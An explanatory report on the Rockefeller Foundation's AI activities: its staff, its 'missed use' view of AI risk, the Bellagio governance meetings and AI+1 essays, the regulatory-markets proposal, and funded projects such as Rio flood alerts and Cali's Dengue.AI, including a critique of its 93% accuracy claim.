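# The Rockefeller Foundation and AI: its leaders, Bellagio meetings, funding and relation to Humanity AI

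## Who directs the Foundation's AI work and what they say about AI risk

The Rockefeller Foundation is a private grant-making foundation in New York, set up in 1913 by the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. It became known for its work in public health and in the green revolution, the spread of high-yield farming through much of the developing world in the twentieth century. Rajiv Shah has been its president since 2017. Under Shah the Foundation has begun working on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by funding its use in advice for small farmers, city and state services, and help for workers whose jobs are changing. It has also hosted meetings on AI governance (the laws, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI) at the Bellagio Center, its conference house on Lake Como in Italy.

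The Foundation is not a founding partner of Humanity AI, the $500 million initiative that ten other US foundations announced in October 2025. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a separate registered charity, receives and manages the initiative's money as its fiscal sponsor.

A private foundation typically invests an endowment, a large sum usually given by one donor or family, and gives away part of the proceeds, so it doesn't depend on customers or voters. Its main tool is the grant, which is money given to a particular organisation for an agreed purpose. Grants produce results that can be counted afterwards, such as the number of farmers who used an app. A convening is an invited working meeting that the funder organises or hosts. It usually costs much less than a large grant, but its results are harder to trace because they may be only a joint statement or new contacts between a few officials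 and researchers. In *Statement From Dr. Rajiv Shah on The Rockefeller Foundation’s 2025 Impact Report*, Shah lists the Bellagio convenings, partnerships and fellowships as ways of "empowering others".

Shah told Bowdoin College students that the Foundation also used its endowment during the Covid-19 pandemic to guarantee purchase orders for tests before anyone knew who would pay for them, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *Shah speaks on public health in Kates Lecture* (2025).

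In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy sent the Foundation a proposal for research on machines with human-like intelligence. According to Causeartist, he coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in that proposal. The Foundation's money led to the Dartmouth Summer Research Project of 1956, which historians commonly treat as the start of the field.

Foundation staff like to recall the Dartmouth funding, but it is weak evidence of present policy. That money paid for basic research, whereas the Rockefeller Foundation now says, in the *Frontier Tech* chapter of its 2025 impact report, "Our role isn't to help invent new AI technology." It describes its job as brokering the connections that put existing tools in local hands.

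### Who decides what

Andrew Sweet runs the AI work day to day. He is Vice President, Innovation, in the President's Office and directs "the AI partnerships and strategy portfolio", according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Andrew Sweet* page. He came to the Foundation in March 2020 to run its Covid-19 response, after working in international development as a Peace Corps volunteer in Togo, a political appointee at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and a consultant at Dalberg Advisors. Emma Cappiello joined in January 2026 as Manager/Lead, Global AI Portfolio. She designs new AI opportunities alongside Sweet, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Emma Cappiello* page.

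Sweet's position close to the president suggests that Shah takes an interest in the subject, but it doesn't show that Sweet controls much money. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Development* describes the AI for Development team as building partnerships between philanthropies, technology companies and organisations on the ground, "partnerships that program teams can invest in". So the AI staff find and match partners, and the teams for food, health, power and other areas decide whether to fund the resulting partnerships. Sweet said in the Causeartist interview that the Foundation works this way because many nonprofits ask it for access to AI tools, technical expertise and people inside the technology companies, and money is not their first request.

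Elizabeth Yee, the executive vice president, oversees the programme teams outside the United States. She spent 17 years in infrastructure finance. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Elizabeth Yee* page lists global programs, regional offices and partnerships as her responsibilities, and the World Economic Forum's *Elizabeth Yee* page adds grantmaking. Her formal role gives her more say than Sweet over what the Foundation funds abroad, including AI projects. The three essays on her Foundation page are about climate, relations with grantees, and gender.

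Derek Kilmer, a Democrat who served six terms in Congress for a district in Washington State, is responsible for this work in the United States. The Foundation named him head of a new US team in October 2024 (*Rockefeller Foundation Bets Big on, Hires New Leader for, U.S. Program*, 2024). As Senior Vice President for U.S. Program and Policy, he leads the work on jobs and economic opportunity as well as the domestic and global policy teams, according to the Foundation's *Derek Kilmer* page. His policy role matters for AI governance because the Foundation deals with legislators and governments through his teams as well as through Bellagio.

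Kilmer's team has its own AI staff. The most exact public account of who has authority over what is an April 2026 job advertisement for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Managing Director, Civic Innovation and AI*. The managing director sets priorities and "guardrails" for AI across the US portfolio, including where the Foundation invests "and what it will not do". For multi-state platforms, the managing director decides on strategy, guardrails and measures of success, while a colleague in charge of national partnerships handles the relationship and the co-funding. The managing director reports to a vice president for US economic opportunity and civic innovation and has a staff of two, a director and a senior associate. The Foundation lists Haifa Badi Uz Zaman as Director, Civic Innovation and AI. In March 2025 it listed the same person under Innovation, so at least one member of the innovation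 staff has since moved to the US programme.

The guardrails in the job advertisement are meant to keep AI projects useful for employment, workable inside public agencies, and in line with "governance, ethical, and operational standards". No part of the job concerns the safety of the underlying models.

Bellagio belongs to the Connected Leaders team. Karo Okandeji, who joined in 2025 as manager for convenings, leads programming at the center, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Karo Okandeji* page. Nicole Rasul manages the residencies, in which individual scholars and practitioners stay at the center to work. Her duties include selecting residents, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Nicole Rasul* page. The March 2025 staff list also listed Paola Bianchi as the center's director.

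These descriptions leave out who gives final approval to an AI grant and how large a grant must be to go to the board. They also don't indicate whose view would prevail if Sweet wanted a project and the programme team did not.

### The argument from missed use

The risk Foundation staff raise most often is that too few people will benefit from AI. Sweet told Causeartist about a phrase heard at the 2026 AI summit in India: "We're not concerned about misuse. We're concerned about missed use." Missed use is the harm done when people who could benefit from AI do not get it. Sweet was repeating what others had said, and he did not endorse it in the interview as a complete view of AI risk. He also called for more people who can discuss AI objectively and practically, rather than as evangelists or critics.

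Tariq Khokhar, then the Foundation's senior data scientist, expressed the same idea before the Foundation used the phrase, in an interview of 20 December 2018 with the development news site Devex. He said in *Innovation at Rockefeller Foundation* (Cheney, 2018) that "everyone talks about the risk" of big data and AI. He granted that "lots of scary things" could come up, but thought the risk of not using these technologies was "equally big". Charities and aid agencies lagged far behind business in using data, and he believed they were missing chances to save lives as a result. Khokhar worked with Zia Khan, then the vice president for innovation, who called for better governance of AI in 2020.

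Sweet's example makes a stronger case than the slogan. Sweet describes a farmer with a diseased crop in a district where one agricultural adviser serves thousands of farms. No agronomist is coming, so the farmer's choice is between an AI system and no advice. Even if the system makes more errors than anyone would accept from a trained adviser, its advice may still be much better than none.

The market won't necessarily fill the gap either. Khokhar's example was real-time maps of crop yields, which development agencies wanted but commercial investors showed no interest in. The Foundation made a similar point about India in *As World Leaders Gather at the UN*, a press release of 23 September 2026 announcing a new institute on AI and livelihoods that it backs there. Nearly 90% of India's workforce is informal, and AI could help large numbers of farmers, artisans and very small businesses, "yet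 investment targets large firms instead". The Foundation calls this missed opportunity "the larger risk", compared with the loss of entry-level office jobs.

The same release states, "The binding constraint is diffusion, not capability." If that is right, waiting for better models does little for the farmer, because the missing step is adapting the models to local languages, offices and habits. Another point in the argument's favour, which neither Sweet nor Khokhar quite makes, is that public debate will tend to undercount the harm caused by not having AI tools. Dangerous advice from a chatbot leaves a victim and perhaps leads to a lawsuit, but nobody can identify the patient who would have been saved if a clinic had been given a tool to catch an illness.

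It makes a good case for spending money on delivery, but it is weaker as a ranking of risks.

There is little evidence that poorer countries see things this way. Causeartist presents the remark as a growing sentiment across many developing economies, but it comes from one summit, and people who travel to an AI summit are more likely than most to want AI. Governments in poorer countries also worry about more than missing out. Sweet himself describes governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America as seeking "AI sovereignty", meaning control over where data is stored, which languages the models handle and who owns the computers.

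Khokhar's version is also dated. In 2018 he had in mind predictive statistics, satellite images, and models that spot crop disease or estimate building damage. A crop-disease classifier can be wrong, but it is of little use to a criminal. The general-purpose models of 2026 can advise farmers on crop disease, and they can also write malicious software. The potential for misuse has therefore grown a great deal, and so has the potential benefit. Khokhar's "equally big" was a judgement about the 2018 tools, and applying it to newer ones requires a fresh argument.

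Preventing misuse of AI does not always conflict with preventing missed use. A government can spread crop advice quickly, put strict conditions on the most capable models, and keep most of the benefits Sweet describes. The two goals conflict only where a safety rule would keep a useful tool from people who need it, and neither Sweet nor Khokhar names such a rule. One example would be a ban on publishing models that local developers adapt.

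Finally, everything depends on the tools working. A farmer who trusts and follows bad advice can end up worse off than with no advice. Khokhar seems to have seen this, since he concluded that "the only responsible thing to do is to make this stuff work".

### What Shah and Kilmer have said

Shah gave his fullest statement on AI in a speech to a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland conference on 26 June 2025. Shah (2025), in *Remarks by Dr. Rajiv J. Shah at the Cleveland Fed*, described AI as following the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions and predicted that it would be "the most profound technological revolution of them all". He warned of exclusion, arguing that such upheavals leave places behind and that the current one had already done so to "too many communities".

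Shah's figures cover the period before AI could have had much effect. Income inequality between places in the United States rose by more than 40% from 1980 to 2021, and about half of today's children earn more than their parents when they grow up, compared with 90% of those born in the 1940s. These figures show the effects of earlier changes, or at least what happened alongside them, and he expects AI to have more of the same effects. His forecast by analogy is reasonable, but the speech contains no separate evidence about AI.

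Shah said he had no full remedy ("I don't know the answer"), but he wanted more of the technology. He said the country needed to work out how to use "free, accessible and universal intelligence" to make a decent life affordable, and that schools had to prepare children for jobs that may not exist yet. He also criticised people who pile up "onerous rules" to preserve the present economy, though his examples were tariffs and price controls, not AI regulation.

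Shah was even more positive about AI at Bowdoin College that September. He said it was a reason to "remain very optimistic" about global health because it could raise the abilities of health workers everywhere. He was working with AI companies on digital tools for community health workers in Africa, Latin America and Asia. The Bowdoin Orient reports no mention of any risk from AI.

Since then AI has been less prominent in what Shah has published under his own name. He doesn't mention it in his statement on the 2025 impact report, although a good part of one chapter is about AI and includes a warning about "AI enclaves", rich communities that pull away from everyone else. His two prominent texts of September 2026 are about foreign policy. *Remarks by Dr. Rajiv J. Shah* (Shah, 2026), a speech of 21 September, opens with the founding of the United Nations and the need to renew cooperation between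 states. *Rockefeller Foundation President* (Shah, 2026), an essay published in Fortune four days later, opens with a poll in 34 countries in which one person in three saw the United States as a threat. AI is not part of the opening argument in either text.

Kilmer has been more direct than Shah about jobs. In Axios' *Rockefeller Foundation's $100M jobs bet targets AI disruption* (2026), published in April, he argued that AI is speeding up economic disruption and pushing working-age Americans out of the labour market. Societies can help people adapt, he said, "or absorb the consequences for decades". In October the Foundation joined more than 20 funders in a larger jobs coalition, and the Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026) quotes him on helping workers "adapt and thrive as work evolves". In both statements he takes the spread of AI as given and focuses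 on the people it affects. He also wants to use AI, for example to speed up building permits for affordable housing.

The table sorts these statements by the risk they name. For Shah, "none found" applies only to the Cleveland speech, the student newspaper's account of the Bowdoin lecture, the impact-report statement and the opening arguments of the two September 2026 texts. He has given many other speeches and interviews since 2023, so "none found" is weak evidence about what he thinks.

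| Risk | Shah | Other staff and unsigned Foundation texts |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of poor people and places | Technological change has left too many communities behind (June 2025) | Khokhar on the cost of not using AI (2018); Sweet, relaying "missed use" (2026); "AI enclaves" (2025 impact report) |
| Lost jobs | Only by implication, in the call to prepare children for new kinds of work (June 2025) | Kilmer on workers pushed out of the labour market (April 2026); thinning entry-level office jobs in poorer countries (press release, September 2026) |
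| Misuse | None found | Khokhar's unspecified "scary things" (2018); Sweet, relaying that others worry about it less (2026) |
| Concentration of power | None found | Sweet on governments that want AI of their own (2026) |
| Loss of control, or another catastrophe | None found | None found |

Shah's audiences and the Foundation's work may explain some of these omissions. He was speaking to regional economists and college students, and a funder of crop advice has little reason to bring up systems that escape human control. But so short a list of dangers is hard to reconcile with the Cleveland speech. If AI will change more than the Industrial Revolution did, its potential harms should be on a similar scale, and unequal access is only one of them. The Bowdoin lecture has the same problem in a field Shah knows well. He hoped that AI tools would improve readiness for the next pandemic, but many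 researchers who study catastrophic misuse fear that AI could help someone start one.

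## The Bellagio meetings on AI governance

The Foundation has run the Bellagio Center since 1959. Sarah Geisenheimer, then the vice president for convenings, wrote in *Applications are Open for 2026 Bellagio Center Convenings* that the center holds about 60 five-day convenings a year. Outside groups can apply to run their own meetings there. According to the Foundation's *Bellagio Center Targeted Call for Convening Proposals*, hosts plan the agenda, choose the participants and are responsible for the results. The center provides room and board but no grant.

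A meeting hosted by the Foundation is weak evidence of its views on AI, because hosting shows only that the staff found the subject worthwhile. In November 2019, for example, an outside group on content moderation and free expression spent five days at the center discussing AI and online transparency, according to the Transatlantic Working Group's *TWG Bellagio Conference Explores Online Transparency and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Foundation's position is easier to see in two meetings that its staff designed, one at Bellagio in October 2019 and one online in December 2020.

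The Rockefeller Foundation's application rules bar lobbying and political campaigning at all convenings, though a group can still discuss a new law at Bellagio.

### The October 2019 meeting

The Foundation's programme that October, "A Month of AI", combined residencies with three week-long conferences. In *We're Designing a Responsible AI Future*, Hunter Goldman, a director on the innovation team and lead organiser of the first conference, described the overall aim as a shared vision of how AI could serve social goals. The first conference was to cover algorithmic bias, institutions to govern AI, and what it means to be a human with agency. Goldman also wanted it to start projects that participants would carry out afterwards, with the first results due no sooner than 30 days after it ended.

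The Foundation had already asked Tobias Rees, who ran a Berggruen Institute programme on technology and human nature, to help it "brainstorm and build a program" on AI and society, according to the institute's *Tobias Rees Selected as a Rockefeller Foundation Resident*.

The Rockefeller Foundation named 45 people, including several of its own staff, in its group photograph of the meeting. The guests included the economist Mariana Mazzucato, Mark Surman of Mozilla and the Brazilian lawyer Ronaldo Lemos.

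Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist, attended the first conference, on 9–12 October. In *Rockefeller Foundation Workshop on Responsible AI Futures* (2019), Arora wrote that the guests came from many disciplines but mainly from the "Anglo-Saxon region", and that US concerns dominated as a result. Participants discussed decentralising technology and the harm done by facial recognition and financial technology. Arora thought people in poorer countries would have started from a different point, because where resources are scarce, large platforms that combine many services can look efficient, governments work closely with companies, and users are enthusiastic about technology.

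All 14 essayists in the report that followed worked mainly for organisations in North America or Europe, which supports what Arora said about the guests. Zia Khan, then the foundation's senior vice president for innovation, conceded in the report's introduction that the meeting lacked some of the voices it needed.

Arora is less convincing on the harms. The essayist Jake Porway, of the charity DataKind, described payment systems in Kenya that collected citizens' data, which creditors then sold. Kenya's government responded with a data protection law modelled on Europe's. So the misuse of financial data was a Kenyan concern too, and enthusiastic users can still need protection. But Arora did anticipate the "missed use" argument that Andrew Sweet relayed in 2026, and the Foundation's position on that point has since moved closer to Arora's than to the 2019 discussion.

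### *AI+1* and the case for new rules

The Rockefeller Foundation published the essays in July 2020 in *AI+1*, with a note that the views were the contributors' and not necessarily its own.

Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company, wrote the opening essay. He argued that fixed rules are bound to fail for systems that constantly change. Whoever governs such systems, he wrote, should choose an outcome, measure it, and keep revising the rules until the system achieves it. He split this work into a lower level, where engineers improve the algorithm, and a higher level, where someone decides what it is for.

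Google, for instance, designed its search engine to satisfy users, and measured their satisfaction by whether they left without repeating the search. That worked well for years. Facebook designed its newsfeed to increase engagement, expecting this to strengthen friendships, but it led to division and addictive behaviour. O'Reilly thought technology companies had become good at the lower level but were struggling with the higher one, because the market pushes them to maximise growth and profit even when this harms users. He compared existing corporations to the superintelligent AI in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story, which destroys humanity in order to make paper clips.

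O'Reilly's diagnosis is stronger than his proposal, because he did not name a body that would choose the outcome for a social network or a penalty for a company that missed it.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote that regulators could not judge whether an algorithm broke competition or discrimination law, because companies treated its workings as trade secrets. She wanted new laws to give regulators, auditors and researchers access. Scrutiny would depend on the company's size and the effect on the public, so a system that handles schoolchildren's data would get far more than one that checks the colour of paint. She also wanted governments to require accountability in their contracts to buy AI.

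Hilary Mason, a data scientist, made the main argument against heavy rules, which was that if every AI model had to pass a review costing about a million dollars, only global companies could afford to use AI models. She suspected that this was why large companies were asking for regulation. Schaake's sliding scale partly answers this objection because small companies would normally face lighter scrutiny, but it does not help a small company whose product is risky.

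Other contributors wanted to change who controls data. Amir Baradaran, Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Richard Whitt proposed separating the storage of personal data from its analysis, so that people could move their data or let someone other than the platform analyse it. Each person could appoint a digital fiduciary, an agent with a legal duty of loyalty, much as a house buyer hires an agent who does not work for the seller. An AI assistant might later do some of this work. The three admitted that nobody could yet build even a prototype. Stefaan Verhulst of New York University more modestly suggested that companies appoint "chief data stewards" to find safe ways of sharing private data for public purposes.

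In the article that launched the essays, the Foundation's staff called for a new system of rule-making that would steer AI towards society's goals instead of the market's, as the existing system did. They added that this did not necessarily mean more regulation. Their model was Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that led to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In his foreword, Shah wrote that the Foundation had a duty to see that AI was "designed responsibly" and that it eased poverty and inequality instead of deepening them.

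The comparison with Bretton Woods is weak because governments negotiated that agreement and could bind themselves to it and fund its institutions. A foundation can bring people together and publish their views, but it cannot make a company or a state follow a rule.

### The December 2020 meeting and regulatory markets

Goldman ended *AI+1* by promising another meeting to start designing a system of AI governance. Covid-19 had closed the Bellagio Center by then, and the Foundation held the meeting online on 4 December 2020. Its partners were Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute.

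In the Rockefeller Foundation's invitation letter, Khan asked participants to move beyond principles and ethical guidelines and work on solutions. Jovana Jankovic (2021), in *SRI and the Rockefeller Foundation partner on building tangible solutions*, noted that the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, Google and Microsoft had discussed or drafted AI principles, but that very few working solutions existed. Khan wanted to build a "field" of AI governance, by which he meant a community with shared ideas, practices and institutions. The Stanford center led the first session, on research questions. The Toronto institute led the second, which Khan expected to produce an initial portfolio of projects.

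The Foundation later made its fullest argument for governing AI in *Bold action and novel approaches*. It argued that new inventions do well without rules at first, but that as their use grows, the public's worries begin to outweigh the need for freedom to experiment. It cited cars, which people feared less once there were speed limits and traffic lights, and drug approval, which helped the pharmaceutical industry grow because independent agencies took responsibility for checking that medicines were safe and effective. The Foundation said it shared governments' concern about AI-driven misinformation, autonomous devices and racial profiling. Its staff have since put more weight on missed opportunities to use AI.

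The drug example also supports Mason. Approval creates trust, but it is slow and expensive, and large companies cope with it better than small ones.

The participants presented their ideas mostly as questions. They asked whether there should be an agency for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration, whether auditors could check models regularly, and whether governments could refuse to buy AI that nobody had approved as safe. The most practical advice was to stop writing rules for "AI" in general and begin with particular uses, since a self-driving car and an algorithm used in bail decisions raise different problems.

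Khan's letter also put "regulatory markets" on the reading list. Gillian Hadfield, the director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and Jack Clark had set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The institute's *Innovating AI Governance* (2020) lists both as participants, Clark as policy director of OpenAI and Hadfield as a senior policy adviser there. Two people with ties to a leading AI company were therefore proposing how governments should regulate such companies. This is a reason to look closely at the incentives, though not an argument against the idea.

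For a company that sells delivery drones, a regulatory market could work like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum number of accidents per thousand flights. It leaves open how to achieve it.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. Each has to show that its methods will keep the drones it oversees within the limit.
3. The drone company must buy oversight from one of these regulators. It can choose which one, and it can switch. The regulator it picks writes the detailed requirements and checks that the company follows them.
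4. The government watches the accident figures for each regulator's customers. If they are too high, it can fine the regulator or take away its licence.

The scheme is appealing because governments struggle to hire people who understand the newest systems, and their rules go out of date quickly. Private regulators could pay for that expertise and would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests. The scheme also fills the gap in O'Reilly's essay, because the government chooses the outcome and someone loses money if it isn't met. The Foundation had favoured something similar in its July 2020 article, in which governments would set social goals and private firms would invent new forms of regulation to meet them.

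The main objection is that the drone company chooses and pays its own regulator, so regulators may compete by being lenient. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to other agencies, and many bad securities got top ratings.

Supporters reply that the government sets the standard and the regulators compete only over how to meet it. A lenient regulator would attract customers for a while, then miss its targets and lose the licence its business depends on.

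That reply works for drone accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but much less well for rare disasters. A careless regulator and a careful one might both go years without a model they oversee helping someone make a biological weapon, and by the time the government could tell the two regulators apart, it would be too late. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods itself for harms of that kind, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to save it from hiring.

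### From 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI, the Rockefeller Foundation published interviews with its 2019 guests O'Reilly, Schaake, Lemos and Hadfield, among others, in the Bellagio Bulletin, its newsletter for the center's alumni. In the same issue, Khan wrote that the Foundation was "redoubling its efforts around AI".

Hadfield proposed that countries set up national registry offices for AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's introduction to the interviews. She compared AI with cars, which people need but governments regulate because they are dangerous. Officials need "a lever that can be pulled" when they discover bad behaviour and want to investigate. Registration would let officials know which systems exist and who answers for them, though it would not by itself make any system safer. In the same issue, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick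 J. McGovern Foundation, wanted developers to test models for their effects on people before releasing them.

The Bellagio center hosted its next known AI meeting from 27 April to 1 May 2026, when the AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly founded with the economist Ilan Strauss, brought 20 experts there. The project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* (2026) describes the programme in detail. The participants were looking for ways to credit and pay the people who produce the text, images and data that AI systems depend on. They discussed Microsoft's marketplace for publishers' content, a public index of the web open to all on equal terms, and technical standards that would let an AI agent pay for what it reads.

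O'Reilly had raised an early form of the problem in *AI+1*, where he complained that more than half of Google searches ended on Google's own pages and sent no visitors to the sites that supplied the information. In 2026 he returned to it with engineers who write internet standards and could build a remedy. In *The Architecture of Participation* (2026), he called the meeting "only the beginning". By then the organisers had produced a report for donors, and they planned to add prototypes and draft standards as they finished them.

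Arora's complaint would apply to this meeting too. Of the 19 participants who shared a biography, only Strauss lists a current post in a developing country, a visiting professorship in Johannesburg. The AI Disclosures Project convened the meeting, so the guest list is weak evidence about the Foundation.

The Foundation did choose the themes under which people could apply. For 2026 convenings, Geisenheimer listed AI that speeds up progress on the United Nations' development goals. None of the 2024 meetings she highlighted was about AI. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced 87 residents for that year, some of them under the heading "Shaping the AI and Technology Landscape", but did not say which residents came under which heading. It gave "Artificial Intelligence for Good" as a theme for 2027. Two of the residents, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, are known for a 2024 article in *Nature*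 warning that scientists who rely on AI may understand less than they think. So the Foundation still admits critics, but its themes are now about using AI well and do not include the call for a new system of rules.

### What came of the proposals

The clearest result of the 2019 meeting was a project that began with a conversation in the center's library. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, met Camille François, a researcher on technology and human rights. They talked about bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, and wondered whether the same method could expose algorithms that harm people. François recalls the conversation in the Rockefeller Foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*. The Foundation then helped pay for the project.

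The Algorithmic Justice League renamed its Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project to Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms, or CRASH. The new name reflected a wider plan. For example, a tenant locked out by a faulty face scanner would be able to report it and reach a lawyer, journalist or community organiser. In January 2022 the team published a study of bug bounties for algorithmic harms. According to Lucy Smith's summary, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), the study's recommendations included better protection for outside researchers and some guarantee of public disclosure. The study was useful, but much less than the reporting system the team had planned.

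The study included a case study of a bias bounty that Twitter tried in 2021. Rumman Chowdhury, who led it, had also been at Bellagio in 2019, but this may be a coincidence.

The Foundation's article on CRASH also mentions bigger victories, including decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to stop or pause their facial recognition products for police. The decisions owe more to Buolamwini's 2018 and 2019 studies than to anything that happened at Bellagio.

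The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets that machine learning needs in poorer countries, is harder to credit to Bellagio. A timeline from the Lacuna Fund (2022) seems to show that the Foundation, Google.org and two government-backed development bodies had seen the need for it before 2019. The Foundation mentioned the fund in July 2020 as one of the practical steps it was taking alongside the essays.

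Some of the proposals resemble later laws. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets regulators demand access to the algorithms of the largest platforms, as Schaake wanted, and its AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk systems. Since 2022, China has required companies to file details of some algorithms with its internet regulator. These similarities are not good evidence that the Bellagio meetings influenced these laws, because the Chinese rule and the first draft of the EU database provision both came before Hadfield's 2023 interview, and European officials had their own reasons to want access to algorithms.

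The larger plans have produced little. No institution modelled on Bretton Woods followed the 2020 article. The Foundation's account of the December meeting contains ideas but not the portfolio of projects that Khan had hoped for, although Jankovic reported plans for another session in spring 2021. Congress did not pass the 2019 bill, praised in the fiduciary proposal, that would have let people hand control of their data to a trusted agent. The Foundation has pointed to the pandemic, which changed priorities a few months after the first meeting.

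Dhar and at least four other outside guests from 2019 also took part in the December 2020 meeting, and O'Reilly returned to Bellagio in 2026 with a meeting of his own.

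## What the Foundation funds and what the projects have shown

By November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation had put more than $18 million into AI, according to its announcement *Rockefeller Foundation and Center for Civic Futures Launch ‘AI Readiness Project’* (2025). The examples it gave were all applications of AI: finding lead water pipes in the United States, supporting economic development in sub-Saharan Africa, forecasting disease and helping farmers. The Foundation has since announced larger programmes, often with other funders, so the headline totals overstate what the Foundation itself pays.

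| Programme | Partners and date | Public amount | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood alerts, Rio de Janeiro | Columbia University; November 2024 | $200,000 | Better warning and recovery in two poor neighbourhoods |
| Dengue forecasts, Cali | Universidad Icesi and the city; December 2024 | No figure found | Fewer dengue cases |
| Resident engagement, Cape Town | Turn.io and the city; after 2023 | No figure found | A say in local government for more residents |
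| Farmer.Chat | Digital Green | Within the $18 million | Higher farm output |
| AI Readiness Project | Center for Civic Futures; November 2025 | No figure found | Responsible use of AI by US state, territorial and tribal governments |
| Development Finance Observatory | ONE Data and Google.org; January 2026 | $4 million, joint | Free access to data on aid and debt |
| Institute for Human Flourishing | Schmidt Philanthropies and the Indian government; September 2026 | No figure found | Higher incomes for vulnerable workers |
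| Emergent Grid Project | Mission 300 Accelerator; September 2026 | No figure found | Electricity for about 85,000 people |
| Cities Deliver | OpenAI Foundation; October 2026 | $50 million, joint | Better services for up to 100 million city residents |

### The first city projects

In 2023 the Foundation and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought together more than 40 civic leaders from six continents. The participants wanted more skilled people, tools and resources for applying AI responsibly. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership*, the Foundation later supported projects in Cali, Cape Town and Rio de Janeiro and plans further grants to several of the partners.

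In Rio, Columbia University's local center works with the city's technology agency and operations center on flood warnings that residents get through a WhatsApp chatbot. One of the project's two neighbourhoods, Jardim Maravilha, has 23,000 residents, as Abbud reports in *How AI Is Helping Rio de Janeiro Respond to Climate Disasters*. People there usually protect their furniture by lifting it onto wooden pallets, which takes time, so even a short warning could save a family's belongings.

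Columbia Global says the city can now warn people in danger before floodwater reaches them. To test that, the project would have to record when each warning arrived, when the flood followed and how many households acted between the two. No such records are known, but the Foundation plans to extend the alerts to more residents and to other kinds of extreme weather.

The Cape Town project also runs on WhatsApp. Turn.io and the city's data analytics hub built an alert service that turns technical data into messages for ward councillors. They also built a platform where residents can report problems by voice or text in several languages, and AI sorts the reports by city service, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Turn.io*.

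Voice messages should help people who find official forms difficult, though residents of an informal settlement in Khayelitsha, a large Cape Town township, told researchers that they would much rather report a problem to a person than through a digital channel. Whether the city repaired more broken taps, and how quickly, would therefore be a better measure of success than the number of messages received.

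### How the dengue system works

Dengue is a viral fever spread by mosquitoes. Cali recorded 1,520 cases per 100,000 people in 2024, against a national average of 937. The city's health department usually reacts once cases have risen, and the Dengue.AI project aims to let it act sooner. Two publications from the university that built the system, Universidad Icesi's *Dengue gives no warning. Cali does* (2026) and Universidad Icesi's *La arquitectura dual de Dengue.IA Cali* (2026), describe how it gets from data to action:

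1. The researchers combine data on weather, past cases, mosquitoes, living conditions and geography. Local weather records were poor, so they convert satellite data into estimates for areas of one square kilometre.
2. A machine learning model forecasts cases up to three weeks ahead in 174 such areas. Its key input is the number of cases four weeks earlier.
3. A second model matches the forecast to local conditions and recommends what to do, drawing on 54 indicators and 19 strategies.
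4. The health department decides where to send crews to fumigate, visit homes or clear the storm drains where mosquitoes breed.

The third step relies on expert opinion because nobody had records of which measures had worked in the past. The team consulted 14 specialists in health, insects and the environment using the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. This is a sensible way to start, but if the experts are mistaken, the system can send a crew to the right street to apply the wrong measure.

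The health department began testing the forecasts in August 2025, and in December the team began using them to develop the recommendations. In May 2026 the city, the university and the Foundation signed an agreement under which the department leads the day-to-day use of both models.

### What the 93% figure means

The Rockefeller Foundation's publicity for Dengue.AI emphasizes the figure of 93% above all others. Its press release *DengueAI* (2026) reports that the system predicts outbreaks with "93% effectiveness", and *Dengue.AI*, a page of its impact report, gives "93% accuracy". Most readers would take this to mean that the system correctly predicts 93 out of 100 outbreaks.

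*DengueIA* (2026), Universidad Icesi's version of the same release, identifies the 93% as a Spearman coefficient, which measures how closely two rankings agree. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the areas by predicted cases and again by actual cases, then takes the difference *d* between each area's two ranks. With *n* areas and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

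Suppose a model predicts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cases in five neighbourhoods, and the true numbers are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The model gets a perfect score of 1 even though it missed nine-tenths of the cases. If it also swapped its predictions for the two worst neighbourhoods, it would still score 0.9.

An accurate ranking helps a department decide where to send a few crews first, but it doesn't show that the model can predict when an outbreak will begin. Crowded districts with many mosquitoes may top the list every month, in which case last month's figures could produce nearly the same ranking. It's unclear from the release whether the coefficient compares areas, weeks or both.

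Dengue.AI still needs to be compared with a simple forecast based only on past cases, particularly since past cases are its key input. *Forecasting Dengue*, a separate study of four Colombian cities including Cali, tested forecasts one, three and six months ahead, built from past cases and climate data, against a model that used only past cases.

In a second, more relevant check, experts from the university and the health department reviewed 91 priority zones over three months to see whether the system had correctly identified rising risk. The university puts the result at about 76%. The Foundation puts it at "more than 90%" in both its English release and its Spanish text, *DengueIA* (2026). All three texts are dated 4 May 2026, and none explains the difference.

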